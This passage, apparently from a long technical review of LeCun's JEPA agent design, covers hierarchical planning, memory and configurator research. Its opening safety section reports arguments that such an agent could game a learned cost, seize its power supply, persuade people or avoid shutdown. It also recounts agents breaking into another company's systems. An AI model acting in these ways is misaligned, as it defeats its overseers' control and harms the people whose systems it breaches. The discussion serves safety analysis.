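Byrnes adds that the agent's search for lower cost leads it to the mistakes. If videos of happy people also lower the cost, the robot may start making them, and it may find that a strange texture lowers the cost further than any real smile. Basing the cost on the learned state instead of raw video might help, but he thinks it would make the labelling harder. For example, a person can feel physically well but be deeply distressed, and the right rating would depend on which of the two the state represents.

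A better procedure may exist, and Byrnes thinks a solution is probably possible, since most people have such drives and some mechanism in the brain must produce them. But his point about search applies to any learned score inside the cost, including one that works well on every example its designers have checked.

### Is such an agent controllable by construction?

Byrnes also objects to the drives that engineers do know how to write. A robot with a cost term for low battery, a good world model and a long planning horizon could foresee that people might decide not to recharge it. It could then lower its expected cost by taking control of its own power supply or persuading people to help. Cost terms for pain and curiosity create similar incentives. He argues that leaving out all three would not be enough, because a capable agent may need curiosity to learn, and useful goals such as designing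 a better solar cell also give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

LeCun has argued that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate, though people confuse the two. This is true of his formula, in which an agent without a term for power gains nothing from power for its own sake. But Byrnes argues that such an agent could still take control as a way to keep its battery charged. His argument applies only to an agent that can plan far ahead and predict what people will do. JEPA planners that get stuck behind a wall in a simulated maze are nowhere near this, so the disagreement is about whether researchers should solve the problem before building their successors. Byrnes would halt the rest of the programme until someone has solved it. LeCun compares the task to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation, according to *Steering the future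 of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of an event at which he spoke.

Vendrov (2022), in *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, is more hopeful than Byrnes about explicit planning, which could let people inspect the states the agent expects to bring about and stop any plan that contains a catastrophe. But he doubts that anyone could predict from a few simple drives what a highly capable agent would do. He expects safety work to resemble the work on self-driving cars, with endless testing of how the parts interact, and suggests that each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) may cost ten times as much as the last. He also warns that training the modules together could lead the world model to learn hidden policies, which would make the plans a poor guide to what the agent is doing.

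The experiments with JEPAs give his idea some support. Since linear functions can recover positions and angles from the latent state, a program could probably check whether a plan brings the gripper too close to a stove. To check for a catastrophe, it would need a function that recognizes one, which is nearly the same function that Byrnes says nobody knows how to write. However, a cruder version could be enough for an inspector that only has to veto plans.

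LeCun had not softened his position by October 2026. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, were "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". The incidents do not test his architecture, which those agents did not use. But his explanation raises doubt about the claim that a built-in objective makes an agent safe. If an agent does exactly what people asked and still breaks into another company's systems, the request left something out. A hard-wired cost can have the same omission, and making the cost immutable would preserve it. The remedy LeCun points to, a better sandbox, limits an agent from outside, whatever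 cost the agent minimizes.

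## Hierarchical prediction and planning

Byrnes's robot that secures its own power supply would have to plan far ahead. A planner that predicts one short step at a time struggles with this because its errors add up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With four possible moves per step, there are $4^{12}$, or nearly 17 million, twelve-step plans. If the planner instead picks one of four options for each of four stages, then plans each stage's three steps separately, it has to compare only $4^4 + 4 \times 4^3 = 512$ possibilities.

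Longer steps would also help the agent beside a wall that has to look nine moves ahead to find the way round. If each prediction covered two moves, five predictions would be enough. The planner could then make the gap in the wall a subgoal, and straight-line distance is a good guide for reaching the gap.

LeCun's example of a hierarchical plan is a commute, which consists of driving to the station and catching a train. Driving to the station begins with leaving the house, and so on down to muscle movements. LeCun wrote that few solutions existed for hierarchical planning, and that most needed someone to define the intermediate actions in advance, but he wanted the agent to learn them.

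In a two-level H-JEPA, the top level predicts further ahead than the lower level and in a more abstract space. It searches for abstract actions that lead to a low final cost. An abstract action is a condition that the lower-level state has to meet for the high-level prediction to come true, such as being at the station by eight. The lower level uses this condition as its cost and searches for movements that satisfy it. LeCun called this top-down procedure greedy and thought it would be better to optimize the actions of all levels together.

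### Director: a hierarchy of decisions

Director, the hierarchical agent from Hafner's group, appeared in the same month as LeCun's paper. According to *Forecaster* (2023), Director's manager network picks a new goal every eight steps. A worker network learns to reach each goal. The goal is a latent state of the world model, which the manager selects through a compact discrete code. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) reports that Director learned from images to perform tasks with very sparse rewards, even though the worker never received the task's reward.

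Director makes decisions at two time scales, but *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that its world model still predicts only one fine-grained step at a time. Director also needs a reward to learn each task. *Forecaster* added a world model with longer steps, which the manager uses for planning, but it is also a reinforcement-learning agent.

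### HWM: two time scales in one latent space

In V-JEPA 2-AC's pick-and-place trials, people supplied images of the intermediate stages. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* introduced HWM in April 2026, which finds such stages itself. The version used in the robot experiments combined a low-level model, trained with the V-JEPA 2-AC recipe, and a high-level model that predicts across segments of up to four seconds. Both models used the same frozen encoder and were trained on about 130 hours of robot recordings.

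A high-level action has to summarize everything the arm does during a segment. HWM learns an action encoder that compresses the recorded movements into four numbers, called a macro-action. With current state $z_1$ and goal $z_g$, planning has two stages:

$$l^* = \arg\min_{l} \| z_g - F^{(2)}(l; z_1) \|_1, \qquad a^* = \arg\min_{a} \| \tilde z_1 - F^{(1)}(a; z_1) \|_1$$

$F^{(2)}$ and $F^{(1)}$ are the high-level and low-level models, each run to the end of the proposed sequence. The planner first finds the macro-actions $l^*$ that should lead to the goal. It then uses $\tilde z_1$, the state $F^{(2)}$ predicts after the first macro-action, as the subgoal for choosing the arm movements $a$. The planner uses CEM for both searches and repeats them after each movement.

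The team tested pick-and-place on ten pairs of start and goal positions, with five trials per pair for each object. They also ran five trials on each of seven drawer tasks. The planners received a single goal image and the gripper's pose in that image.

| Controller | Form of the goal | Cup | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC without hierarchy | Image | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 10 of 35 (about 30%) |
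| HWM | Image | 35 of 50 (70%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 25 of 35 (about 70%) |
| Octo | Image | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST-DROID | Words | 52% | 18% | not tested |
| $\pi_{0.5}$-DROID | Words | 68% | 36% | not tested |

These results are less certain than the trial counts suggest. Repeating a task nearly always gave the same outcome, so fifty trials across ten tasks provide little more evidence than ten trials would. HWM reliably moved the cup in seven of ten tasks and the box in six of ten, and completed five of the seven drawer tasks. The planner without hierarchy completed only the two drawer tasks that needed a simple push or pull.

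The comparison with the $\pi$ models, which are VLAs, is less direct because they received written instructions, and the team had to try several wordings. When told to put the cup on the shelf, one policy moved toward a shelf in the background. "Put the cup on the plate" worked, so the team marked the target with a plate. The $\pi$ models also had a wrist camera, which HWM did not use. The team did not test them on the drawer tasks because Octo had broken the drawer.

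In another experiment, people also supplied an image of the grasp, and both the ordinary V-JEPA 2-AC planner and HWM succeeded in 80% of trials with each object. The low-level model could therefore already predict the necessary movements. The ordinary planner failed with only the final image because the gripper first has to reach for the object, which can take it further from the final state. With only that image, HWM's hierarchy provided most of the benefit of the human-made subgoals.

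The high-level model was also more accurate than the low-level model when predicting more than 1.5 seconds ahead, though less accurate up to about one second. It needs one prediction to look two seconds ahead, while the low-level model may need 16 in a row. In an outside reproduction, *vjepa2-hwm*, the single long prediction did better at every interval from 0.25 to 4 seconds. The reproduction's planning results were much weaker. In an offline test, the cosine between the first planned movement and the recorded one was 0.116 with hierarchy and 0.079 without (1 means the same direction).

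On Push-T, HWM used DINO-WM as its low-level model. Hierarchy raised the success rate from 84% to 89% when goals were 25 steps away, and from 17% to 61% when they were 75 steps away. At 75 steps, a model without hierarchy but with about as many parameters as the two levels together reached 15%, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain.

The macro-actions must be neither too simple nor too rich. When each had fewer than four numbers, the Franka planner often produced invalid plans. With many more, it set subgoals that the low-level planner could not reach. The high-level model doesn't account for what the low-level planner can do, so the high-level planner can choose a plan that the low-level planner can't carry out.

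HWM predicts at two time scales, as LeCun proposed, but both levels use the same representation, so it describes the scene in the same terms whether it predicts four seconds or a fraction of a second ahead.

### H-JEPA: a separate space for each level

In October 2026, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, gave each level its own learned space. Both lead authors had worked on HWM, and LeCun is a co-author of both papers. In the simulated tasks, the lowest level is LeWM. Each higher level encodes every second state of the level below and combines the two intervening actions into a macro-action, so each of its steps covers twice as much time. With $N$ levels, the loss is

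$$L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \left[ \| F^{(\ell)}(z^{(\ell)}_{\le t}, a^{(\ell)}_{\le t}) - z^{(\ell)}_{t+1} \|^2 + \lambda_\ell\, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z^{(\ell)}) \right]$$

This is LeWM's loss, applied at every level. All levels train together, and the higher levels' prediction errors also adjust the encoders below them.

Planning runs from the top down, using gradient descent at each level. The lower level encodes its predicted state with the higher level's encoder and measures the distance to the subgoal in that representation. If the higher level's representation omits the position of an ant's legs, the lower level can put the legs anywhere as long as the body reaches the right place. The subgoal therefore works much like LeCun's condition. One difference is that LeCun's condition is the abstract action itself, whereas H-JEPA's is the state that the macro-action should produce.

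The table shows average success over three training runs, with 50 tasks per environment. FourRoom has a maze with an irrelevant moving dot, AntMaze has a simulated four-legged robot, and Cube has an arm that picks up a cube.

| Environment | LeWM, one level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| FourRoom | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
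| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

On AntMaze, the three-level model also needed less computation for planning than LeWM. For a direct comparison with HWM, Zhang and colleagues trained hierarchies in which the higher levels reused the lowest level's representation. These also beat LeWM on average in all four environments, so longer steps help even without separate representation spaces. Giving each level its own space nearly doubled success on AntMaze at three levels and helped moderately on Cube, but made little difference on FourRoom and Push-T.

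Another experiment kept the planner on the lowest level, without subgoals, but measured the distance to the goal in a higher level's space. With the three-level FourRoom model, this raised the success rate from 43% to 71%. Using the best higher level for the distance also helped on AntMaze, but the three-level model reached only 22% this way, compared with 73% for its full hierarchy. Most of the improvement on AntMaze came from combining the higher-level distance with subgoals. On Cube and Push-T, higher-level distances brought no clear benefit.

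Subgoals also give the planner a cost that falls more steadily along a good route. Zhang and colleagues measured how consistently the cost fell along expert routes through AntMaze, on a scale where 1 means that it never rose. The ordinary distance to the final goal scored 0.48, and the distance to the next subgoal scored 0.94.

### When higher levels become more abstract

LeCun expected a higher level to drop whatever it could not predict far ahead. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small networks to recover facts about the scene from each level's representation. On AntMaze, the ant's position remained easy to recover at every level, while its pose became harder to recover at higher levels. The irrelevant dot in FourRoom also became harder to recover at higher levels. The dot occasionally jumps to a random place, so a prediction over a longer interval is more likely to span a jump.

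This happened only where some parts of the scene changed much faster than others. In FourRoom, AntMaze and a humanoid simulation, the fastest part changed 3 to 13 times as fast as the slowest. In Push-T, Cube and the DROID robot videos, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.6, and the second level kept nearly everything. The evidence for learned abstraction is therefore weakest for manipulation, which is what most robots in this field are meant to do.

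Deeper hierarchies also need longer recordings. A training sample must contain four states at the top level, which takes 16 time steps with one level and 121 with four. Push-T recordings last 125 steps on average, so the four-level model could use only 14% as many samples as LeWM. That probably explains its drop to 1%, but four levels also did worse than three in the other environments.

The levels may also need different data. In a two-level test on AntMaze, the highest success rate, 67%, came from training the lower level on random exploration and the upper level on purposeful routes. Swapping the two datasets reduced success to 2%. LeCun had left open whether to train the levels together or one after another. This result favours training them separately, because Zhang and colleagues' method of joint training gives both levels the same data.

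### An encoder that remembers only the room

H-JEPA's original loss failed completely on DROID, a dataset recorded in many different places. Within one clip, the background hardly changes, while the arm moves in ways that are harder to predict. The encoder can therefore leave out the arm and give every frame of a clip the same code for its room. The predictor then achieves zero error by repeating that code.

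This differs from ordinary collapse because different rooms still get different codes. If those codes follow a Gaussian distribution across rooms, the encoder also satisfies SIGReg. Zhang and colleagues proved that no regularizer that depends only on the overall distribution of representations can rule this out. VICReg, LeCun's main example in 2022, is one such regularizer. His aim of keeping as much information as possible about the input would exclude such an encoder, but the method he suggested for achieving it does not.

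The remedy is inverse dynamics, the loss for recovering actions that PLDM already used:

$$L_{\mathrm{idm}} = \| I(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \|^2$$

If both states only identify the room, the network $I$ cannot infer from them how the arm moved, so this error stays high. In the DROID tests, SIGReg without inverse dynamics kept the representation varied, but the resulting plans were hardly better than leaving the arm still. Inverse dynamics without SIGReg also failed, but planning worked when the two were combined.

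This means the method needs recordings that include actions. Zhang and colleagues also tried to prevent the failure without action data, by rewarding the encoder when its representation changed over time. This stopped the predictor from just repeating its input, but none of these models clearly did better than leaving the arm idle.

The DROID test used stored recordings rather than a live robot. The team gave the planner the first and last frames of 16 pick-and-place clips, each about seven seconds long, and compared the planned gripper path with the recorded one. H-JEPA's plans matched the recordings more closely than those of a one-level model or an HWM-style hierarchy, both of which also used inverse dynamics. In simulation, the same measure was only a rough guide to success. On Cube, no attempt succeeded below a certain score, but most attempts above it also failed. The DROID test is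 reasonable evidence that H-JEPA plans better than the other two, but it doesn't measure how often a robot would pick up the object.

### Slow searches and bad subgoals

Hierarchy doesn't remove the weaknesses of the search at each level. *WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, examined 30 trained H-JEPA models and found that the gradient search took up to 97.7% of the running time. Episodes could average 92.5 seconds, even on a fast GPU. On Push-T, the search's plans had a much lower predicted cost than those from a network trained partly on demonstrations (16.9 against 73.7), but they succeeded less often (in 42% of trials against 48%). If the top level of a hierarchy makes this kind of error, its bad subgoal misdirects every level below.

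Li and colleagues replaced most of the search with networks that propose several plans at each level, and used the world model to pick the plan with the lowest predicted cost. They trained the networks to reduce the predicted cost while staying close to recorded actions. Episodes ran 10 to 19 times faster on the longer tasks, and success rates rose by up to 33 percentage points across the benchmarks. H-JEPA's published success rates were therefore partly limited by a weak planner, and the same world models can achieve higher rates with a better one.

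### Predicting one skill at a time

H-JEPA divides its levels by fixed lengths of time, but tasks often divide more naturally where an action ends. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) trains a JEPA to predict the result of a whole skill, such as moving a block, in one step. A separate policy turns the chosen skill into 256 control steps. The robot then observes the blocks again and replans.

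The best version was tested on simulated tasks that needed up to 14 skills, and it succeeded in more than 90% of those that needed six or fewer. It used hand-written labels for the skills and rules for when each was possible, for example that a block can't move while another rests on it. LeCun hoped to avoid this kind of predefined vocabulary. A version that learned its own codes for the skills did as well on single-skill tasks, but its success rate fell to between half and three quarters of that level on tasks with two to five skills. Much of the labels' advantage came from the rules about which actions were possible.

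The learned version still needed demonstrations already divided into skills, and it received block positions instead of camera images. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues found that beyond six skills, the search limited success, not the world model. Longer steps delay the rapid growth in the number of possible plans but don't prevent it.

### From seconds to a commute

By the functional standard, hierarchical prediction and planning now exist at small scale, whereas in 2022 one could fairly say that nobody had built LeCun's hierarchy. The hardest task supporting this judgment is pick-and-place, which HWM performed on a real robot arm from a single goal image. H-JEPA comes much closer to LeCun's specification. It learns representation spaces at several levels, predicts further ahead at higher levels, trains without rewards or reconstruction, and plans using gradients, but it has controlled only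 simulated bodies.

LeCun asked whether anyone could build such a hierarchy and train it from video, but HWM and H-JEPA both need a record of the actions. Zhang and colleagues propose learning from video without recorded actions as future work, and the failure on varied rooms shows why this is hard.

The time scale is still far shorter than a commute. If the lowest level takes steps of 0.2 seconds, as on DROID, and each higher level doubles the step length, as in the simulations, reaching steps of about seven minutes would take eleven more levels. A single training sample would then have to cover about 20 minutes of uninterrupted recording. Larger strides would reduce the number of levels but not the length of the recordings. Training on segments of variable duration might give more useful subgoals. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for H-JEPA, and HWM already did it for its robot.

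HWM and H-JEPA also plan strictly from the top down, without the joint optimization that LeCun preferred. If the lower level can't find a way to reach a subgoal, the upper level can't revise the plan until the robot has moved, and must then plan again from wherever the robot ends up. The HWM paper suggests using information from the lower-level planner to choose subgoals.

LeCun's full design also has a latent variable at every level to represent uncertainty, which HWM and H-JEPA lack. This may matter little in tabletop tasks that last a few seconds, but someone planning a commute an hour ahead has to allow for unpredictable events such as missing a train.

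## Short-term memory

A commuter who drives to the station in the morning has to remember in the evening where the car is, long after it went out of sight. In the 2022 design, this is work for the short-term memory module, which has three jobs:

- It holds the current state of the world, including the parts that the sensors can't see at the moment.
- It holds the states that the world model imagines during planning.
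- It stores states, both real and imagined, with the time and their intrinsic cost, so that the critic can learn to predict that cost.

LeCun wants the world model to read and write to this memory so that it can fill gaps in the sensor data and correct inconsistencies. A Mode-1 policy may read it too. Holding the current state is the hardest of the three jobs, because the memory has to retain facts while the agent does other things.

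### One entry for each thing

Most neural networks pass the whole state of the world from one step to the next as a single array of numbers. LeCun considers this inefficient, because a typical action changes very little. If someone carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, only the bottle and the two rooms change. He therefore proposes a memory with a separate entry for each object or place. Entry $j$ has a key $k_j$ that identifies the object or place and a value $v_j$ that describes its state.

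To read the memory, the world model sends a query $q$ and gets back a weighted average of the values:

$$\mathrm{Mem}(q) = \sum_j c_j v_j, \qquad c_j = \frac{e^{m_j}}{\gamma + \sum_k e^{m_k}}, \qquad m_j = \mathrm{Match}(k_j, q)$$

To write a new value $r$, it computes the same weights and moves each entry towards $r$ in proportion to its weight:

$$v_j \leftarrow c_j\, r + (1 - c_j)\, v_j$$

LeCun calls Match a measure of dissimilarity, but this formula gives the largest weight to the highest score, so it works only if Match measures similarity.

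Suppose the memory has entries for the bottle, the kitchen and the dining room, and for simplicity each value is a single number. The bottle's value is 0 if the bottle is in the kitchen and 1 if it is in the dining room. Each room's value is 1 if it contains the bottle and 0 if it doesn't. A query scores 6 against the right key and 1 against the other two, and $\gamma$ is 1. The right entry then has a weight of $403.4/409.9 = 0.984$, and the others each have $2.7/409.9 = 0.007$. Moving the bottle to the other room changes all three values, so it takes three writes.

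| | Bottle | Kitchen | Dining room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After writing 1 to the bottle | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| After writing 0 to the kitchen | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| After writing 1 to the dining room | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Each write almost completely replaces one entry and barely changes the others. If the agent now queries the memory for the bottle's location, the memory returns 0.97, which is close to the value for "dining room". Every step is differentiable, so training can adjust the keys, the queries and what the agent writes.

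The constant $\gamma$ helps the agent detect something new. If a cat walks in and the query for it scores −3 against each of the three keys, the weights add up to only 0.13. Without $\gamma$ they would always add up to 1, however poor the match. A low total can trigger the creation of a new memory entry with the query as its key, so the agent can remember the cat after seeing it once.

The small changes to other entries can add up, though. At a weight of 0.0066 per write, an entry keeps about 51% of its original value after 100 writes to other entries. Raising the score for the right key from 6 to 12 would increase this to more than 99%. LeCun also allows a threshold that sets small weights to zero, which would prevent these changes entirely.

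LeCun's equations don't separate real states from imagined ones. If a planner considers moving the bottle back and writes the imagined result over the bottle's real position, the agent will then have a false record of where the bottle is. A planner like TD-MPC's, which samples 512 action sequences at a time, would need 512 versions of the memory. Each could be small, because it only has to record what its plan changes.

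### A corkscrew in a drawer

Planners already have simpler ways to keep information about the past, and a household task illustrates their limits. A robot puts a corkscrew in a drawer, closes it, and needs the corkscrew ten minutes later. Every image in between shows the same closed drawer. At V-JEPA 2-AC's rate of four frames per second, ten minutes is 2,400 frames.

Most JEPA planners use a context window, which gives the predictor the last few frames. Terver and colleagues tried training windows of 1 to 14 frames and recommend 3 for simulated navigation and 5 for manipulation with a real arm. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2-AC on clips of 16 frames, or four seconds. All of these windows are far shorter than ten minutes. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor can use earlier frames in a clip, but in the paper's planning formula, each search starts from only the current image and arm position. Maes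 and colleagues describe planning with LeWM in the same way.

A longer window would require much more computation for V-JEPA 2-AC, which represents each frame by 256 vectors and compares them with those of earlier frames. Going from 16 frames to 2,400 would multiply the number of comparisons by about 22,500. LeWM uses one vector per frame, so its 2,400 vectors would be fewer than the 4,096 that V-JEPA 2-AC already handles. Computation is therefore not the main obstacle to a longer window for a compact model like LeWM. The model would still need long training recordings in which early events matter much later, and a typical Push-T recording lasts only 125 steps.

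A recurrent state, like Dreamer's, doesn't need the window because it carries a summary of the past from step to step. According to *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026), such a summary is crucial because the current frame may not show whether an object is behind an obstacle or whether the robot has already been down a corridor. The summary could also hold the corkscrew's location, but that information would have to survive 2,400 updates. If each update preserved 99.9% of it, about 9% would be left at the end.

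*UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) presents a JEPA whose predictor can't lose information in this way. It represents the agent's uncertain belief as a density matrix, a tool from quantum mechanics, and the predictor changes this matrix only through exactly reversible operations. In one test, models had to predict the direction of a hidden velocity five steps ahead. UWM-JEPA was right 77% of the time, while a comparable recurrent JEPA gave the same answer every time and scored 53%. But when both models had to predict more than ten steps without new observations, a linear function could recover little or nothing about the hidden state from either. UWM-JEPA's full matrix still contained the information, but not in the part that the function could read, which suggests that a memory must also keep information in a form the agent can retrieve.

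The third substitute is a stored dataset of past episodes, such as a replay buffer. It may well contain the frame that shows the corkscrew going into the drawer, but agents such as Dreamer and LeWM use the dataset for training and don't look anything up in it while acting. LeWM's dataset also contains no costs for a critic to learn from.

| | Current state | Imagined states | States with costs | Corkscrew after ten minutes |
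|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | For a few seconds | During a search | No | Lost |
| Recurrent state | As long as the updates preserve it | During a search or imagined practice | No | Possible, but hard to preserve |
| Stored dataset | No | No | If someone recorded rewards or costs | Recorded, but out of the planner's reach |
| LeCun's key-value memory | Until the next write to that entry | Yes, if kept apart from real ones | Yes | Available |

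*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that when an agent can't see everything, memory is a necessary part of estimating the state. LeCun treats memory the same way. A robot that has forgotten the corkscrew has a wrong estimate of the state of its kitchen, and a better predictor or search won't correct it.

### Slots without a way to write

Few world models keep anything like a list of objects and their states. In a survey of simulators, Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of 163 papers that built a world model let a program query an object's state or a physical parameter while the model was running.

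*MemWM* (Sun and Zhu, 2026) is the closest match to LeCun's memory equations in a JEPA planner. It adds a memory bank to LeWM, with ten slots of 192 numbers and a key for each slot. The model uses the current latent state as a query to retrieve a weighted average of the slots, much as in LeCun's read equation. The predictor runs once with this average as an extra input and then again with the action. Two additional loss terms keep the slots different from one another and spread their use over time.

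On Push-T, the two-room maze, the two-joint arm and the cube, the model succeeded in 89.9% of trials on average, compared with 85.8% for LeWM and 89.3% for DINO-WM. It also performed well with more distant goals. On the two-joint arm, its success rate was about 90% for goals 25 steps away and 88% for goals 50 steps away.

However, the gain depended on the number of slots and the two extra loss terms. The average was 86.0% with 15 slots and 85.7% with 20, about the same as LeWM without any memory. With ten slots but without the extra loss terms, it fell to 83.5%.

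This memory also can't solve the corkscrew problem. Sun and Zhu mention writing to the slots but give no rule for it, and their planning procedure doesn't include it. The slots and keys are trained weights that stay the same across episodes, so the retrieved average depends only on the current latent state. If two kitchens look the same now, the model retrieves the same thing in both, even if the corkscrew is in the drawer in only one. The slots seem to hold general knowledge about the stages of a task. On Push-T, one slot was most active as the agent approached the block, and another when it began to push.

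*InJePA* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "memory" in yet another sense. Its planner, built on V-JEPA 2.1, guides a four-legged robot to the place shown in a goal image. The memory is an encoding of recent frames, past actions and the goal, so it works like a context window. The robot reached 84% of its goals in standard trials but only 36% in trials labelled "out of view". The best competing planner's success rates were 88% and 11%.

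The kitchen planner of Feng and colleagues finds a hidden fridge by exploring uncertain places. This makes sense for something the robot has never seen, but it is a slow way to find a corkscrew that the robot put away itself.

Writable stores exist outside JEPAs. *MemWM* (2026) describes a different system with the same name as Sun and Zhu's. For each candidate action, it retrieves relevant records from a memory bank and predicts the next state in text. After acting, it can add the actual result to the bank for use in later predictions. LeCun described this cycle of reading and writing, but with learned representations instead of text.

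*MemoWM* (2026) uses the world model's predictions to decide what to store. It keeps only information that is both hard to recover from those predictions and important for later tasks. This substantially reduced the resources the memory used without hurting performance. In the kitchen, a good world model can predict that the drawer is still closed, but the memory has to record which drawer the corkscrew is in.

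### Robots that have to remember

Researchers have tested memory more directly in robot policies than in JEPA planners. *Remember what you did?* (2026) lists five recent memory benchmarks for robots: MemoryBench, RoboMME, RMBench, MIKASA-Robo and LIBERO-Mem. They require a robot to remember, for example, what it saw earlier, which object it handled or how much of the task it has completed.

Results on a physical robot are still poor. *RMBench* (2026) tested four policies on a two-armed robot in three tasks that involved putting back, rearranging and covering blocks. Each policy learned from 100 human demonstrations per task and then attempted each task 40 times.

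| Policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| Mem-0, which has a memory mechanism | 22.5% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 5.8% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% |
| ACT, another imitation method | 0% |

Mem-0 did best on all three tasks, but it was the only policy with a memory in the comparison, because the two other candidates would not run on that robot. Most of Mem-0's failures came from handling the blocks imprecisely rather than choosing the wrong step, so a low score on a memory task may be a poor measure of memory.

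*MemoAct* (2026) deals with this by having people watch recordings of the failures and sort them. A robot may do the steps in the wrong order, forget how the scene looked at the start, repeat a step the wrong number of times, or miss the object. Opening the wrong drawer would count as forgetting the scene, while finding the right drawer but dropping the corkscrew would count as missing the object.

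Most of these tasks concern what a robot has seen. *Remember what you did?* adds tasks that depend on what the robot has done, and introduces CAMP, a policy that learns a compact memory from its own past actions. For example, a camera may not show whether the robot has already tried to open a jammed drawer. The stored states in LeCun's design may include the agent's past actions, so the design also allows this kind of memory.

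### Why a predictor has little reason to remember

By the functional standard, parts of the memory module exist. Planners store imagined states while they search, and reinforcement-learning agents use replay buffers to train a critic. Policies with a memory can also keep track of things that are no longer in view, but Mem-0 usually failed the block tasks, which are the hardest physical test of this ability.

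The specification standard requires a differentiable store that the world model reads and updates as it acts. No JEPA planner appears to have one as of December 2026. Sun and Zhu implemented only the reading, and the text-based system implements both reading and updating but isn't a JEPA.

The usual way of training JEPAs may be part of the reason. Their loss measures how well the model predicts the next representation. Remembering that the corkscrew is in the closed drawer improves that prediction only when the drawer opens, which may affect a few frames out of 2,400. Training must then trace the error back to what the model stored ten minutes earlier.

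LeCun's write rule would help with this last step. When the agent writes to other entries, the gradient for entry $j$ shrinks by the same factor, $1 - c_j$, as the entry's value. If a threshold sets the weight $c_j$ to zero for those writes, the gradient passes through them unchanged. The model would still need training recordings in which somebody comes back for the corkscrew.

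## The configurator

In LeCun's 2022 design, the configurator sets the agent's next step, such as having a robot open the drawer where it remembers the corkscrew is. LeCun includes this module so that the agent can reuse the same circuits and share knowledge between tasks. For example, a model of how kitchens work should need only minor changes to go from washing up to making tea. He therefore imagines a generic world model in which the configurator changes a small portion of the parameters for each task.

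The configurator has two functions, tuning the other modules for a task and splitting the task into subgoals. LeCun describes several ways to do the tuning but writes about the splitting, "Precisely how to do that is not specified."

### Tuning the other modules

LeCun suggests changing the weights in the lowest layers of an agent's vision network when it has to detect simple shapes quickly, and adjusting a higher layer, which represents objects and how they relate, when it has to screw two parts together. The configurator could also adjust the cost. A network could learn to measure how far the world is from satisfying a condition such as "is the nut set on the screw?", and the configurator would select which condition to measure.

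His simplest mechanism is to add input tokens to a transformer, a network that represents each object or image patch by a vector called a token. Each layer updates a token with a weighted average of information from the others. It sets the weights by matching a query computed from that token with keys from the others, much as LeCun's memory does but without the constant $\gamma$. Suppose the gripper's query scores 1 against both a kettle and a cat. If we ignore all other tokens, each gets half the weight. An extra token for "make tea" can change the gripper's token in one layer, and therefore its query in the next. If the new query scores 4 against the kettle and still 1 against the cat, the kettle gets 95% of the weight. The network's parameters stay the same, so the agent can switch tasks instantly, but the network must have learned in training what the extra token means.

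The multitask version of TD-MPC2 uses a learned vector $e$ for each task, called a task embedding, and gives it to all five of its networks:

$$z = h(x, e), \quad z' = d(z, a, e), \quad r = R(z, a, e), \quad q = Q(z, a, e), \quad a \sim p(z, e)$$

A task embedding conditions the encoder, the dynamics model, the reward predictor, the value function and the policy, so it tunes perception, the world model, the cost and the actor together. Training adjusts the embeddings along with the networks, so nobody has to specify how walking resembles running. Earlier training also helps the agent learn new tasks, which supports LeCun's argument about shared knowledge. But a person chooses the agent's task, and the embedding stays the same for the whole episode.

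A hypernetwork, whose outputs are the weights of another network, could change much more. It would also be large. LeWM's predictor has 10 million parameters, so a hypernetwork with 500 units before its output layer would need 5 billion weights in that layer alone. A cheaper version outputs only a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for each feature $h$ of the other network:

$$h' = \gamma \odot h + \beta$$

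where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. For 192 features, this takes 384 numbers per layer, which is close to LeCun's idea of changing a small portion of the parameters. Such a network could tune one module or several, depending on where its outputs go.

Language can also specify the configuration. *World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites LeCun's configurator as the idea behind its model, ConfigWM. The model's encoder takes an image and a written query that identifies, for example, the block to push. The team trained the encoder on pairs of images, one with distracting objects and one without, to predict the representation of the clean image from the cluttered one. They used a contrastive loss, the kind LeCun argued against. They then froze the encoder and trained a world model like LeWM on its output.

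The tests used the two-room maze, Push-T and the cube task, with up to eight moving distractors that looked like the target. With eight distractors, ConfigWM kept 83.8% of the success rate it had with none, while the other world models kept 42.0%, although every model had trained on scenes with the same number of distractors. A query for the wrong object cut ConfigWM's success rate from 67.8% to 31.6%, barely above the 29.1% of random actions, which shows that the query controls what information reaches the planner.

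It tunes only perception, though. The dynamics model and the search stay the same, and the cost changes only because the encoder applies the same query to the goal image. LAGO uses its instruction to predict subgoals, so it configures the cost, not the encoder. In a VLA, perception and action are usually parts of one large network, so counting the modules that the instruction tunes makes little sense.

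### Learning the next step from demonstrations

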